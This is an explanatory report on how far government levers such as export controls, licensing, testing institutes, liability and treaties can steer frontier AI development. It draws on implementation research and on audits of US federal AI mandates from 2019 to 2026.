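# How well can high-level government action steer advanced AI development?

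## What does it mean for a government to steer AI, and what can it act on?

Since the early 2020s, governments have tried to influence how companies develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They have restricted chip sales, passed AI safety laws, founded public institutes that test new models, made agreements with developers and funded their own computing facilities. Most of this activity concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability of their time, and the few companies that train them, known as frontier developers. The main frontier developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent build rival systems.

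Demand for government action grew in 2026. Security incidents occurred during tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and on 22 October governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A president or minister can announce a response within a day, but it is a separate, partly empirical question whether the announcement changes what companies build, when they build it and what precautions they take.

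### Steering, and how to tell that it happened

High-level government action is a decision by a head of government, a legislature, a cabinet department or a group of states. Implementers are the agencies, inspectors, standards bodies, auditors and regulated companies that must then carry out the decision. Steering means changing the pace, direction, location or safety of AI development in the way intended, compared with what would have happened otherwise.

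The words "from what would have happened otherwise" make the test counterfactual. If a company would have done what a rule requires anyway, the rule has not steered it. It therefore helps to separate outputs from outcomes. Outputs are what a policy directly produces, such as rules, reports or audits, while outcomes are the changes in the world that policymakers meant to cause.

Suppose a legislature requires five frontier developers to test each new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks before release. A year later, all five have filed reports. If four of them ran such tests before the law existed, the law changed the behaviour of only one company. If that company released its model on the planned date without fixing anything the tests found, all it did differently was test and report. The law's output would be five reports, but it may have had no effect on outcomes.

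The effect of a policy is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so analysts estimate it from a company's earlier conduct, from companies outside the law's reach, or from the trend before the law. Each of these estimates is shaky because there are so few frontier developers and they all watch one another. A company may also start testing because it expects a law, in which case part of the law's effect comes before the law itself. A rule that only copies current practice can still have an effect later, when competition tempts a company to drop the practice.

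Financial markets also make it harder to tell what a government's actions caused. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that 52% of fund managers in Bank of America's November survey expected at least one of the big data-centre operators to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. If construction slows in 2027, a government with a new AI law could easily take credit for a slowdown that investors caused.

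Governments can steer AI by speeding it up or changing its direction, as well as by slowing it down. In July 2026 the US government pledged $5 billion to boost AI in publicly backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), while the White House's senior science adviser told lawmakers that federal research funding as a whole would fall in 2027. Together these decisions shift public science towards AI. Britain has funded both acceleration and precaution from the same plan. Its £2 billion AI programme included £240 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, as well as a twentyfold expansion of public research computing and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit (Civil Service World, *Spending Review*). In October 2026 British ministers also promised £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect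 biological threats. That funding aims to influence the direction of the work without changing the pace of frontier development.

### What a frontier developer needs

Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute, or processing power, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. The hardware comes from a supply chain that crosses several countries. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists the chain's main firms as they stood around 2023. Carl Zeiss in Germany makes the optics for ASML, the Dutch company whose extreme-ultraviolet machines print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Japanese firms supply the light-sensitive chemicals. TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States manufacture advanced chips designed by companies such as Nvidia and AMD. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron together held about 93% of the market for DRAM,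 the standard type of working memory.

When so few firms supply an input that everyone needs, it may be a chokepoint, a scarce input that lets a government control everyone who uses it. Whether a government can use a chokepoint depends partly on where the suppliers are based. The US government has direct authority over Nvidia, but it needs the Dutch government's help, or some means of pressure, to restrict ASML.

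The chips then go into data centres, which need land, cooling and a lot of electricity. Google and Meta build their own, while other developers rent. Oracle, for instance, builds data centres for OpenAI, and it delivered more than 300,000 graphics processors to customers in a single quarter, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. Late supply, rather than a lack of money, sometimes limits how fast companies can add capacity. In October 2026 Microsoft lowered its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

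Capital is nevertheless becoming a constraint. Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, against $542.9 billion of cash from their operations, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*. They last outspent their cash flow in 2011. Companies in that position depend more on lenders and shareholders, so they are more exposed to government policy and anything else that changes those investors' expectations.

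The last two things AI developers need are skilled people and buyers. Fairly few researchers know how to train advanced models, and many of them could work in another country. Demand looked firm in mid-2026. In a PYMNTS survey of 180 senior technology executives at large US companies, 73% expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year and none planned a cut.

### The levers, and who has to act

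*Advanced AI Governance* defines a lever as a tool an actor can use to shape AI development itself, the conditions around it, or the choices of other actors. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* (2025) sorts government tools into binding rules, softer guidance, investment, procurement and informal influence. These categories are useful, but for steering AI, it matters at least as much which of a developer's needs a tool acts on and how many people must cooperate before it has any effect.

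**Licensing** acts directly on developers. A licensing law bars companies from training or releasing certain models without permission, so the state can impose conditions before any harm occurs. The legislature has to authorize licensing and define which models need a license. An agency then needs staff who can evaluate applications, and courts have to uphold its refusals when companies challenge them.

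**Liability law** can make a developer pay for the damage its model causes, which gives it a financial reason to take precautions. Insurers may also insist on them. Legislatures can write new liability rules, and courts can extend old doctrines without waiting for a statute. But somebody must first suffer a harm, trace it to the model and sue a defendant that can pay. Liability also can't make a developer bear the full cost of a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it.

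**Testing by public institutes** gives officials information about AI models. Britain's institute examines the most powerful models before release, but it depends on developers to grant access. The findings change a model only if the developer chooses to act on them or another body has the power to compel it. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación, contrasts the looser arrangements for AI with car safety, where US government researchers crash cars, publish the results and prescribe national standards. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

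**Export controls** act on chips and the machines that make them. An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a licence before sending listed goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. It can change where companies build AI and how much compute a rival country has. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules, but the controls also depend on exporters checking their customers and allied governments restricting their own suppliers. The lists also go out of date. *Advanced AI Governance* recounts how the US struggled to keep its Cold War controls on high-performance computers up to date with the hardware. How far chip controls have slowed China is disputed.

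**Permits** determine where data centres can be built and when they can draw electricity. Planning authorities, grid operators and utility regulators make these decisions, and many of them answer to a state or town rather than the national government. A president who wants faster construction needs their cooperation or a law that overrides them. These bodies can also delay a project for years even when nobody has made a decision about AI policy.

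**Spending** and **procurement** create incentives. Public money can pay for research that companies neglect, build computing facilities for universities, or support a national industry, but legislators must appropriate it and an agency must spend it well. As a customer, a government can write safety or security terms into its contracts, but purchasing officers have to enforce those terms, and the company has to want the contract enough to accept them. In a growing private market, losing one public customer may not hurt a company much. Immigration rules can also increase the supply of researchers through wider visa routes or reduce it through stricter vetting.

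Some of the strongest tools are **emergency powers**. The US options in *Advanced AI Governance* include the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president make companies prioritise government orders; secrecy orders on inventions; and, at the extreme, nationalisation of companies or computing hardware. These powers could change who controls a frontier model within weeks. Using them requires a president willing to invoke them, officials who know what to do with a seized data centre, engineers who keep working, and courts that let the action stand.

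**Informal pressure** needs the fewest people. It requires only an official with a credible threat and an executive who gives way, so it works fast but can vanish when either of them leaves their job. The Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies without legislation, as Rishi Sunak's government in Britain did when it obtained access for its institute to models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic before launch. The Global Network Initiative's *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Development* describes these cases and warns of a harsher form, "jawboning", in which officials threaten regulation or withhold benefits until a company alters its models. Governments also press one another. The Trump administration's trade threats against the European Union over its Digital Services Act, for example, may affect how US companies comply with that law.

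**Treaties** require the most groundwork. States have to negotiate them, ratify them, write them into domestic law and find a way to verify compliance. They are also the only tool on this list designed to bind rival governments jointly, which matters if each hesitates to regulate for fear that the other will not. Their obvious weakness is that they are slow. Governments spent nearly twenty years on a treaty to protect biodiversity in the high seas.

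In each of these cases, a policy passes through several parties before it reaches a developer, and it can become weaker at each step.

### Private and public money

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expected to spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years before, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Their planned spending rose over the year, from at least $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October by Fitzgerald's count. Most of this is for AI, but the total also includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing.

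The US body that assesses new models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, until recently CAISI), receives up to $10 million a year, according to the congressional statement in Federal Budget IQ. La Nación reports that $10 million is about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, which Mint's *AI oversight* puts at about £66 million. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put the US centre into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Britain promised its institute a further £120 million in October.

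Export enforcement has more to spend than the US testing centre. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million for BIS, which has to police far more than AI chips. By PYMNTS's count, the five largest spenders, including Oracle, were together spending roughly $2.5 billion a day. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the testing centre's annual budget in about six minutes and the proposed BIS budget in about four hours.

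These ratios bear on whether a government can hire people who understand the systems, check what companies tell it and keep doing so as the number of models grows. A body with $10 million a year has to leave some things unexamined. The ratios don't measure power, because a legislature can forbid something at little cost, and testing a model costs far less than building the data centre it runs on.

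### Decisive, marginal, or decisive at a few points

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for decisive government action in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US national-security state to take a leading part in building the most powerful systems by about 2028, because he thought no private company could secure or control technology of such military importance. States have powers of compulsion that no developer can match, including the power to seize or stop a project. But Aschenbrenner's forecast also requires a government that can direct the project well, which is a separate ability.

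*The future of AI is already written* (2025), by the founders of the start-up Mechanize, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that technologies arrive once their prerequisites exist and the incentives are strong enough, and that if one country abstains, another goes ahead. Human choice would then have little influence over whether AI comes to automate most work. *Advanced AI Governance* gives counterexamples to this form of technological determinism, citing weapon systems, nuclear power, geoengineering and genetically modified crops as technologies that regulation, public opposition or chance slowed or stopped. The argument also doesn't settle whether governments can steer AI, because a two-year delay or a safer design would count as steering even if AI were certain to automate most work.

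Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues make the main argument for chokepoints in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but chips are physical, so governments can detect them, count them and deny them to particular buyers. The supply chain that produces them is also very concentrated. On this view, a state could achieve a good deal by controlling hardware even if it achieves little by regulating software in general. The case weakens if other countries build their own supply chains or if developers learn to do more with fewer chips. It is also more about quantity than conduct, because a government can know exactly how many chips a company owns without knowing whether the company uses them carefully.

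## Why do policies lose effect between decision and result?

Since the early 1970s, political scientists have studied how policies lose effect between decision and result, mostly in job creation, schooling and health care. They call the difference between what policymakers intended and what implementers did the implementation gap. *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975) says implementation starts only after a legislature has passed a law and committed funds, or after a court has ruled. By that definition, if the House bill to put the US testing centre into law dies before a vote, it won't be an implementation failure, because Congress will not have made a decision to implement.

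### The Oakland project

The best-known case is a jobs programme in Oakland, California. The Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, funded the construction of a hangar and a terminal. A private company was to lease the terminal, expand its business and hire workers from minority groups. The money was available, local leaders seemed willing and there was little open conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened (O'Toole, 2011, *The EDA in Oakland*).

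In *Implementation* (1984, first published in 1973), Pressman and Wildavsky attributed the failure to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character", not to sabotage or a lack of funds. Participants had to obtain a long series of approvals and then keep to their agreements. Pressman and Wildavsky called this "the complexity of joint action".

They also expressed this as a probability. The Oakland project needed about 70 clearances, points at which a participant had to agree before the project could go on. If each participant agrees independently with probability *p*, the chance that all 70 agree is *p*⁷⁰. That chance is about 0.49 when *p* is 0.99, and about 0.03 when *p* is 0.95. At 0.95, failure becomes more likely than success once a project needs 14 clearances.

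Many federal programmes succeed, although this reasoning implies that hardly any should. Elinor Bowen argued in 1982 that the calculation leaves out what competent implementers do. They ask again after a refusal, package several clearances into one decision, and cut the policy down so that it needs fewer agreements. They also build momentum, so that later participants join because earlier ones have. The table applies two of these tactics to the Oakland figure.

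| Chance of agreement at each decision | 70 clearances, one attempt each | 70 clearances, up to two attempts each | 10 packages of 7, one attempt each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.0006 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

A second attempt raises the middle row from 0.03 to 0.84. This estimate is generous because it assumes that a person who has refused once is as likely to agree as anyone else. Someone who objects to the policy itself will probably refuse again. The last column is also generous because it assumes that an official approves seven requests as readily as one.

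Alexander went further than Bowen in *Improbable Implementation* (1989), concluding that the proof depends on its assumptions, the probabilities have no empirical basis, and the model fits only one special case of implementation. O'Toole adds that Pressman and Wildavsky fitted their theory to the Oakland story afterwards, so the case illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

The 0.03 should therefore not be taken as an estimate. Even with these objections, though, a policy that needs several agreements can't be more likely to succeed than the least likely of them, however closely the decisions are linked. Repeated attempts can raise that chance, but they take time. A safety rule may do nothing if developers have replaced the model it covers by the time it takes effect, whereas a jobs programme that arrives three years late still creates jobs.

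### Implementers with aims of their own

Many implementers can agree to a policy and then do something else, a possibility the multiplication argument leaves out. A principal-agent problem arises when one party has to rely on another whose aims differ and who knows more about the work. Legislators have this problem with agencies because they can't watch everything officials do. In 1987 Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast described the result as **bureaucratic drift**, in which the agency moves the policy towards its own preferences and away from those of the politicians who enacted it.

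The dispute over herring boats in the Supreme Court case *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) shows how hard drift can be to identify. Congress had let fishery managers require boats to carry observers who collect conservation data. It had named three groups of vessels that must pay for the observers, and for two of them it capped the fees at 2% or 3% of the value of the catch. Atlantic herring boats were in none of the three groups. The National Marine Fisheries Service had at one point paid for their observers, but in 2020 it approved a rule that could make the owners pay up to $710 a day. The agency estimated that this could cut an owner's annual returns by up to 20%. The owners thought the agency had taken a power that Congress never gave it, while the agency thought it was filling a gap. Because Congress had left the matter open, comparing the rule with the statute was not enough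 to settle whether this was drift.

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast expected politicians to limit drift through procedure. If an agency has to publish its proposals, take comments and justify its choices, the groups that won in the legislature can defend their gains. The evidence for this is mixed at best. Neal Woods used a survey of US state administrators to study three kinds of required analysis, including cost–benefit tests. In states that required such analysis, administrators thought elected officials had less influence over the content of rules. This runs against the theory, although the survey measured perceptions and the association doesn't prove that the analysis caused the loss of influence.

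**Regulatory capture** is drift towards the interests of the regulated industry. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* describes a related pattern in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. After Congress changed how Medicare pays doctors, the agency in charge took comments on its proposed rules and responded more to physicians who expected fee cuts than to the people the new system was supposed to benefit. That isn't conclusive evidence of capture, because people who stand to lose money may also have the best information about what is wrong with a proposal.

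An AI agency would face a worse version of the same difficulty. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) points to extreme differences in information between developers and policymakers, and cites an estimate that 60% of new machine-learning PhDs went into industry in 2020 and less than 2% into government. An agency with few experts has to ask developers which tests are meaningful and which safeguards are practical. Even if the developers answer honestly, the agency may end up with rules that suit them.

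**Vague or contested goals** weaken a policy even when everyone involved means well. In 1995 Richard Matland distinguished ambiguity about what a policy means from conflict over whether people want it. When both are low, implementation depends mostly on resources. When the goal is clear but contested, the outcome depends on who has the power to impose their view. When the goal is unclear but uncontroversial, the outcome depends on local conditions, and different places end up with different policies. When a policy is both vague and contested, it may remain symbolic, or each locality may do whatever its strongest coalition wants.

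Lawrence and colleagues report that a New York City task force on automated decision systems split, largely because its members couldn't agree on what counted as such a system. They also blame vague mandates and unclear reporting lines for some of federal agencies' trouble with their AI duties. Legislators often choose vague words on purpose, since a bill that leaves "unreasonable risk" undefined can win votes from people who wouldn't agree on a definition, and the disagreement then passes to the agency.

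**Front-line discretion** is the freedom of the people who carry out a policy to decide what it means in practice. Michael Lipsky called them street-level bureaucrats. Teachers, police officers and welfare workers have more cases than they can handle, so they develop coping routines, and the public experiences those routines as the policy. Lipsky and Richard Weatherley studied a 1970s Massachusetts law that required schools to assess children with special needs individually. School staff had too little time to assess every child this way, so they rationed assessments and took shortcuts. Williams (1980), in *The Implementation Perspective*, concluded from social programmes that policy should focus on the point where local organisations deliver a service, because their capacity largely determines who benefits.

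The people who carry out AI policy are often private employees. An engineer decides how hard to search for a dangerous capability, and an auditor decides whether an incomplete record is good enough. No minister supervises them, and their employers can reward them for finishing on time, so their decisions are harder for a government to influence than those of a teacher it employs.

### What courts can undo

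Courts can remove a rule after an agency has spent years writing it. In the United States, judges can strike down a regulation because the agency gave poor reasons for it or because Congress never authorised it. They generally can't write a replacement, so a successful challenge leaves the old situation in place until the agency tries again.

For forty years, a doctrine called **Chevron deference**, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case, protected agencies from some of these challenges. If Congress had clearly addressed the question at issue, judges had to follow the statute. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if they would have read the law differently.

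The Institute for Law & AI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024) illustrates Chevron deference with a dispute about electric motors. Congress had let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and the department applied them to motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers argued that motors of 1 to 3 horsepower were too powerful to count as small. The court found the word ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the rule stood. Without Chevron, the court would have had to find the best reading of "small" itself, and the manufacturers would have had a better chance of winning.

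The lower courts had upheld the herring rule, most of them by deferring to the agency. The Supreme Court took the dispute only to decide the future of the Chevron doctrine, which it overruled in June 2024. Judges must now decide for themselves whether an agency has stayed within its authority. They can still give weight to an agency's expertise, but only as far as its reasoning persuades them. Earlier decisions that relied on Chevron remain in force, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2024) saw the ruling as part of a wider effort by the Court to limit federal agencies' power over health, safety, finance and the environment.

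The change matters most where an agency applies an old statute to a new technology. The Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, but that wording dates from 1938, and its meaning for AI products is open to dispute. The Institute for Law & AI, writing before the ruling, expected more challenges of this kind to succeed and agencies to become more cautious in anticipation. That caution would be difficult to measure, because nobody sees the rules that an agency decides not to propose. The loss of deference also constrains an administration that reads a statute narrowly to avoid regulating AI, since it too has to convince a judge that its reading is the best one.

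### One AI rule, from statute to company

Suppose Congress passes a law that requires developers to protect the weights of frontier models from theft. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. In a statement to a 2023 Senate forum, the Institute for Law & AI urged Congress to create such a duty, noting that Meta's LLaMA model had leaked a week after the company announced it. The probabilities and percentages in this example are invented.

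The statute has to give an agency enough authority to act, and there is a 0.9 chance that it does. The agency then has to write a rule that keeps to the law's purpose and survives in court. Staff shortages, lobbying and lawsuits make this harder, so the chance of success is 0.7. Next, a standards body has to turn "adequate security" into technical requirements that somebody can check. Many of its members work for the companies concerned, and the chance that it succeeds is 0.8. Finally, auditors need the access and skill to notice when a protection is documented but not in place, and there is a 0.7 chance that they have both.

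Each of these steps is more likely to succeed than to fail, but the chance that they all succeed is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.35.

Even then, the result depends on how fully the companies' security teams implement the law. Suppose the law covers models that account for 80% of the theft risk, the teams put 75% of the required protection in place, and full protection would halve thefts of those models. If the benefit is proportional to the protection in place, the law prevents 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5, or 30%, of all thefts. Multiplying this by the 0.35 chance of getting this far gives an expected reduction of about 11%.

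That figure is too pessimistic in one respect, because it is calculated as if a failure at any step left no effect. A poor standard may still make some companies improve their security. The steps also depend on one another. A determined government can raise the odds at several of them together by hiring capable staff and defending the rule in court, while a hostile one can lower them all. But other parts of the example are too optimistic. Thieves may turn to models that the law doesn't cover. The Institute for Law & AI also notes that penalties for stolen weights could give developers a reason to publish their weights, since public weights can't be stolen. And if companies would have adopted half of the protections anyway, that half isn't an effect of the law.

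The multiplication helps decide where to focus effort. Extending coverage from 80% to 100% would make the law at most a quarter more effective, while protections that stopped every theft instead of half would double its effect. Legislators can easily spend months debating which companies a law should cover while nobody checks whether the required measures work.

### Remedies and their limits

Pressman and Wildavsky's account suggests cutting steps, but that has drawbacks. If Congress wrote the security standard into the statute and skipped the standards body, it would lose the engineers who know which measures work, and it would have to pass another law whenever the threat changed. Many steps also exist for a good reason. Public comment gives outsiders a chance to correct mistakes, and court review stops officials from using powers they don't have.

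Other remedies try to make the existing steps work better. Early studies of implementation were very pessimistic. *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Approaches to Implementation Research* (Sabatier, 1986) describes how Sabatier and Daniel Mazmanian responded by looking for the legal and political conditions under which a central decision takes effect. Clear instructions are one such condition. Lawrence and colleagues recommend that AI mandates specify which agencies must comply and which applications the mandates cover. They also recommend specifying how to interpret an agency's silence, so that the public can tell whether an agency that publishes nothing has no AI systems or has ignored the order.

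Clear duties reduce drift, but a definition that is precise today may soon fail to cover the most important models. Congress can instead give the Commerce Department explicit discretion to define "frontier model". A court would then ask whether the department's definition falls within that discretion, not whether it is the single best reading of the term. This makes the rule easier to defend in court but gives the agency more room to drift, so legislators have to weigh the two risks.

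Deadlines show when an agency is late and let outsiders hold it to a date, but officials can meet them with a thin report. Money helps when agencies lack staff. Lawrence and colleagues cite research on 22,000 regulations under review at the White House budget office. It found that vacant leadership posts, too few staff and heavy workloads hindered presidents' priority rules. For AI, though, money may work slowly, because agencies still have to find people who understand frontier models and are willing to work for a government salary.

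Richard Elmore proposed a more radical change at the end of the 1970s, which he called **backward mapping**. Policymakers usually start with their own goal, list the steps that others should take and then define a satisfactory outcome. An exercise in *Epi. 247*, a health course at UCSF, sets out this forward method and then has students reverse it. They begin with the people closest to the problem, typically front-line staff and patients, and describe as exactly as possible the choices that affect it. In Elmore's method, the designer then works upwards, asking at each level how far that organisation can influence the behaviour and what resources it would need. The underlying reason, according to *Democratic Policy Implementation in an Ambiguous World* (2023), is that policies solve problems only when they change how people behave.

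For the theft law, a designer would start with an engineer who can copy a model's weights. She may have this access because restricting it would slow experiments. The security team could limit her access if managers accepted the delay. An auditor could check the limits if the company had to show live access records, and an agency could support the auditor if it had the power to demand those records and staff who could read them. The resulting statute might be short, with strict access limits and a right to inspect. A designer who started from the top might have begun with a definition of frontier models and an annual security report, and never considered the engineer.

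Backward mapping works only if the designer can find out what people are doing. A health official can watch nurses at work, but a legislator can't easily see who has access to a developer's servers or why. Much of that information has to come from the company, which can then present the behaviour it prefers as the only practical option. The method suits policies that help people do something better. If a government wants developers to stop a profitable training run, knowing the engineers' habits will help it detect a breach, but it will still need the power to make the company comply.

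## Have agencies carried out the AI policies they were given?

The fullest evidence comes from the United States, where researchers and auditors have checked federal AI mandates one requirement at a time. Agencies implemented the mandates of 2019 and 2020 poorly and those of 2023 much better. A new president then cancelled most of the 2023 mandates.

### The first count

Lawrence and colleagues examined two executive orders that Donald Trump signed in 2019 and 2020, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. The 2019 order promoted AI research and told agencies to plan how they would regulate the technology. The 2020 order and the act mostly concerned the government's own use of AI. The researchers read all three texts line by line, picked out 45 instructions (an agency "shall publish" or "shall review" something) and searched for public evidence that the government had carried out each one. Where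 an instruction was ambiguous, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

By November 2022 the researchers could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of the requirements. Their detailed breakdown gives a lower figure. Agencies had implemented about 27% and missed 16%, and the researchers couldn't determine the status of the other 58%. Agencies did worst on the act of Congress, missing all four of its deadlines, including one for guidance on buying AI and one for creating a federal job category for AI specialists. They also finished some work very late. The White House budget office, for example, published its memo on regulating AI about 16 months after the deadline.

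That memo required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans listing the statutes that let them regulate AI and the rules they were considering. It didn't name the agencies it covered, so the researchers asked, got no answer and drew up their own list of 41. Five had published a plan and 36 (88%) had not. The five plans varied widely. The health department listed 11 statutes and four planned regulatory actions, while the Department of Energy, which also counts as compliant, wrote "None" in every section.

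The 2020 order also required agencies to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies, 76% had no inventory, but many of them may have had no AI to report. Among 49 that an earlier survey had found using AI, 47% had no inventory. Some published inventories had obvious gaps. Customs and Border Protection runs a facial recognition system for travellers and describes it on a public website, but the system was missing from its department's inventory.

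The study relied on public documents, so an agency that did the work without publicly documenting it would be counted as unconfirmed. This seriously limits what the 58% figure can show, but it matters less for the plans and inventories, which agencies were required to publish. The researchers also had few comparable studies of other policy areas, so they couldn't show that agencies handle AI mandates worse than other mandates. They blamed the vague mandates and a shortage of expertise and leadership, but acknowledged that officials may also not have expected the 2020 order to last, because Trump signed it in December, weeks before he left office.

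### Executive Order 14110

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which covered the safety of advanced models, the government's use of AI and the hiring of specialists, among other topics. Researchers at Stanford's AI institute, HAI, divided the order into 150 requirements and tracked them.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) covers the first 90 days of the executive order on AI. The White House said that agencies had completed all 21 requirements due by then, but the researchers could confirm only 11 as fully implemented and counted eight more as in progress. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* reports that by day 180 they could confirm 49 of the 69 requirements that had come due and that the White House claimed as complete. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found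 in *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the requirements it selected.

| Mandates | Requirements checked | Fully implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Two orders and one act, 2019–2020 | 45 | about 27% |
| Order 14110, due by day 90 | 21 | 52% |
| Order 14110, due by day 180 | 69 | 71% |
| Order 14110, GAO's selection | 13 | 100% |

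The rows aren't directly comparable. Stanford counted only what it could verify from public evidence, whereas GAO could ask agencies for documents and interview their officials. GAO also chose requirements that were due by March 2024, affected the whole government and had clear deliverables, and tasks with clear deliverables are easier to finish than most. Two of the 13 required an agency only to "consider" doing something. GAO's score also doesn't reflect lateness. The General Services Administration was due to issue a framework for approving new cloud technologies in January 2024 and issued it in late June, and GAO marked the requirement as fully implemented.

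Even so, agencies had improved. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that 86% of 35 large agencies had published either a plan for complying with the new rules on their own use of AI or a statement that they used no AI. The comparable figure for the earlier regulatory plans was 12%. Part of the increase comes from counting only large agencies. Of all 266 agencies in the study, 55 (about 21%) had published either document.

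Stanford HAI credited the improvement to better drafting and more attention. Biden's order defined tasks clearly, named the office responsible for each and set deadlines. Congress had held hearings after the 2022 findings, and the White House published a list of what agencies had done. These changes happened at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Many of the early tasks were also modest, such as setting up a task force or asking the public for comments.

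New money probably explains little of it. In their 2025 budget requests, 65% of agencies requested no money specifically for AI. Those that did wanted an average of $270,000 to run their chief AI officer's office, excluding the Defense Department's $435 million request. Among publicly named chief AI officers, 89% already held another post, such as chief information officer. Hiring did increase, however. Government Executive's *Agencies have met all AI mandates for management and talent, watchdog says* reported that officials told GAO they had brought more than 150 people into AI and related roles.

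Publishing a plan is also weak evidence that an agency controls its AI. Only a third of the agencies that filed plans said they had set up safeguards and oversight for generative AI, and about a fifth explained how these worked. After interviewing officials, the Stanford researchers warned that tight deadlines could encourage a culture of "compliance theater", according to FedScoop's *Stanford report*.

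The order's most direct demand on frontier developers, made under the Defense Production Act, was that they report to the Commerce Department on their most powerful models. Stanford HAI could only mark this requirement as in progress, because the department didn't disclose what companies had reported. Implementation is therefore best documented for the parts of the order furthest from frontier development.

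### Revocation and the Trump administration's deadlines

Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day back in office in January 2025. This removed the basis for developers' reporting duty, which came from the order itself. The AI inventories remained because Congress had put them into law in 2022, and a president couldn't cancel them alone. The budget office replaced Biden's rules for agencies' use of AI with its own but kept many of the same safeguards, including testing before deployment, impact assessments and a way for people to appeal. By July 2025, GAO counted 94 AI requirements in laws, orders and guidance that applied across the government.

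Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply these safeguards to "high-impact" AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on the safeguards for all 90 of its deployed high-impact systems and stopped using four others. NASA said its only high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that an independent review was unfinished. The Department of Energy relabelled two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, which exempted them. That may well be the right label for an office assistant, but outsiders can't easily tell whether an agency relabelled a tool to correct a mistake or to avoid the safeguards.

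Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither answered nor posted an updated inventory, though they may have complied without saying so. Homeland Security had also been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. But it uses a facial recognition app in law enforcement, and the public would want to see the safeguards on a system like that.

Smaller agencies struggled with older duties, such as publishing inventories of their AI uses. The Small Business Administration published its first in March 2026, after missing that year's January deadline and more than three years after Congress made inventories compulsory. Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. By February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled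 three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The department had 378 recorded AI uses at that time (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*).

One of Trump's orders, Executive Order 14409, concerns frontier models. Signed on 2 June 2026, it gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before release. The task included a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. Participating developers give the government up to 30 days of access to any model above a secret threshold before they release it to selected partners. Officials finished roughly on schedule but, CBS News reported, did not publish the result.

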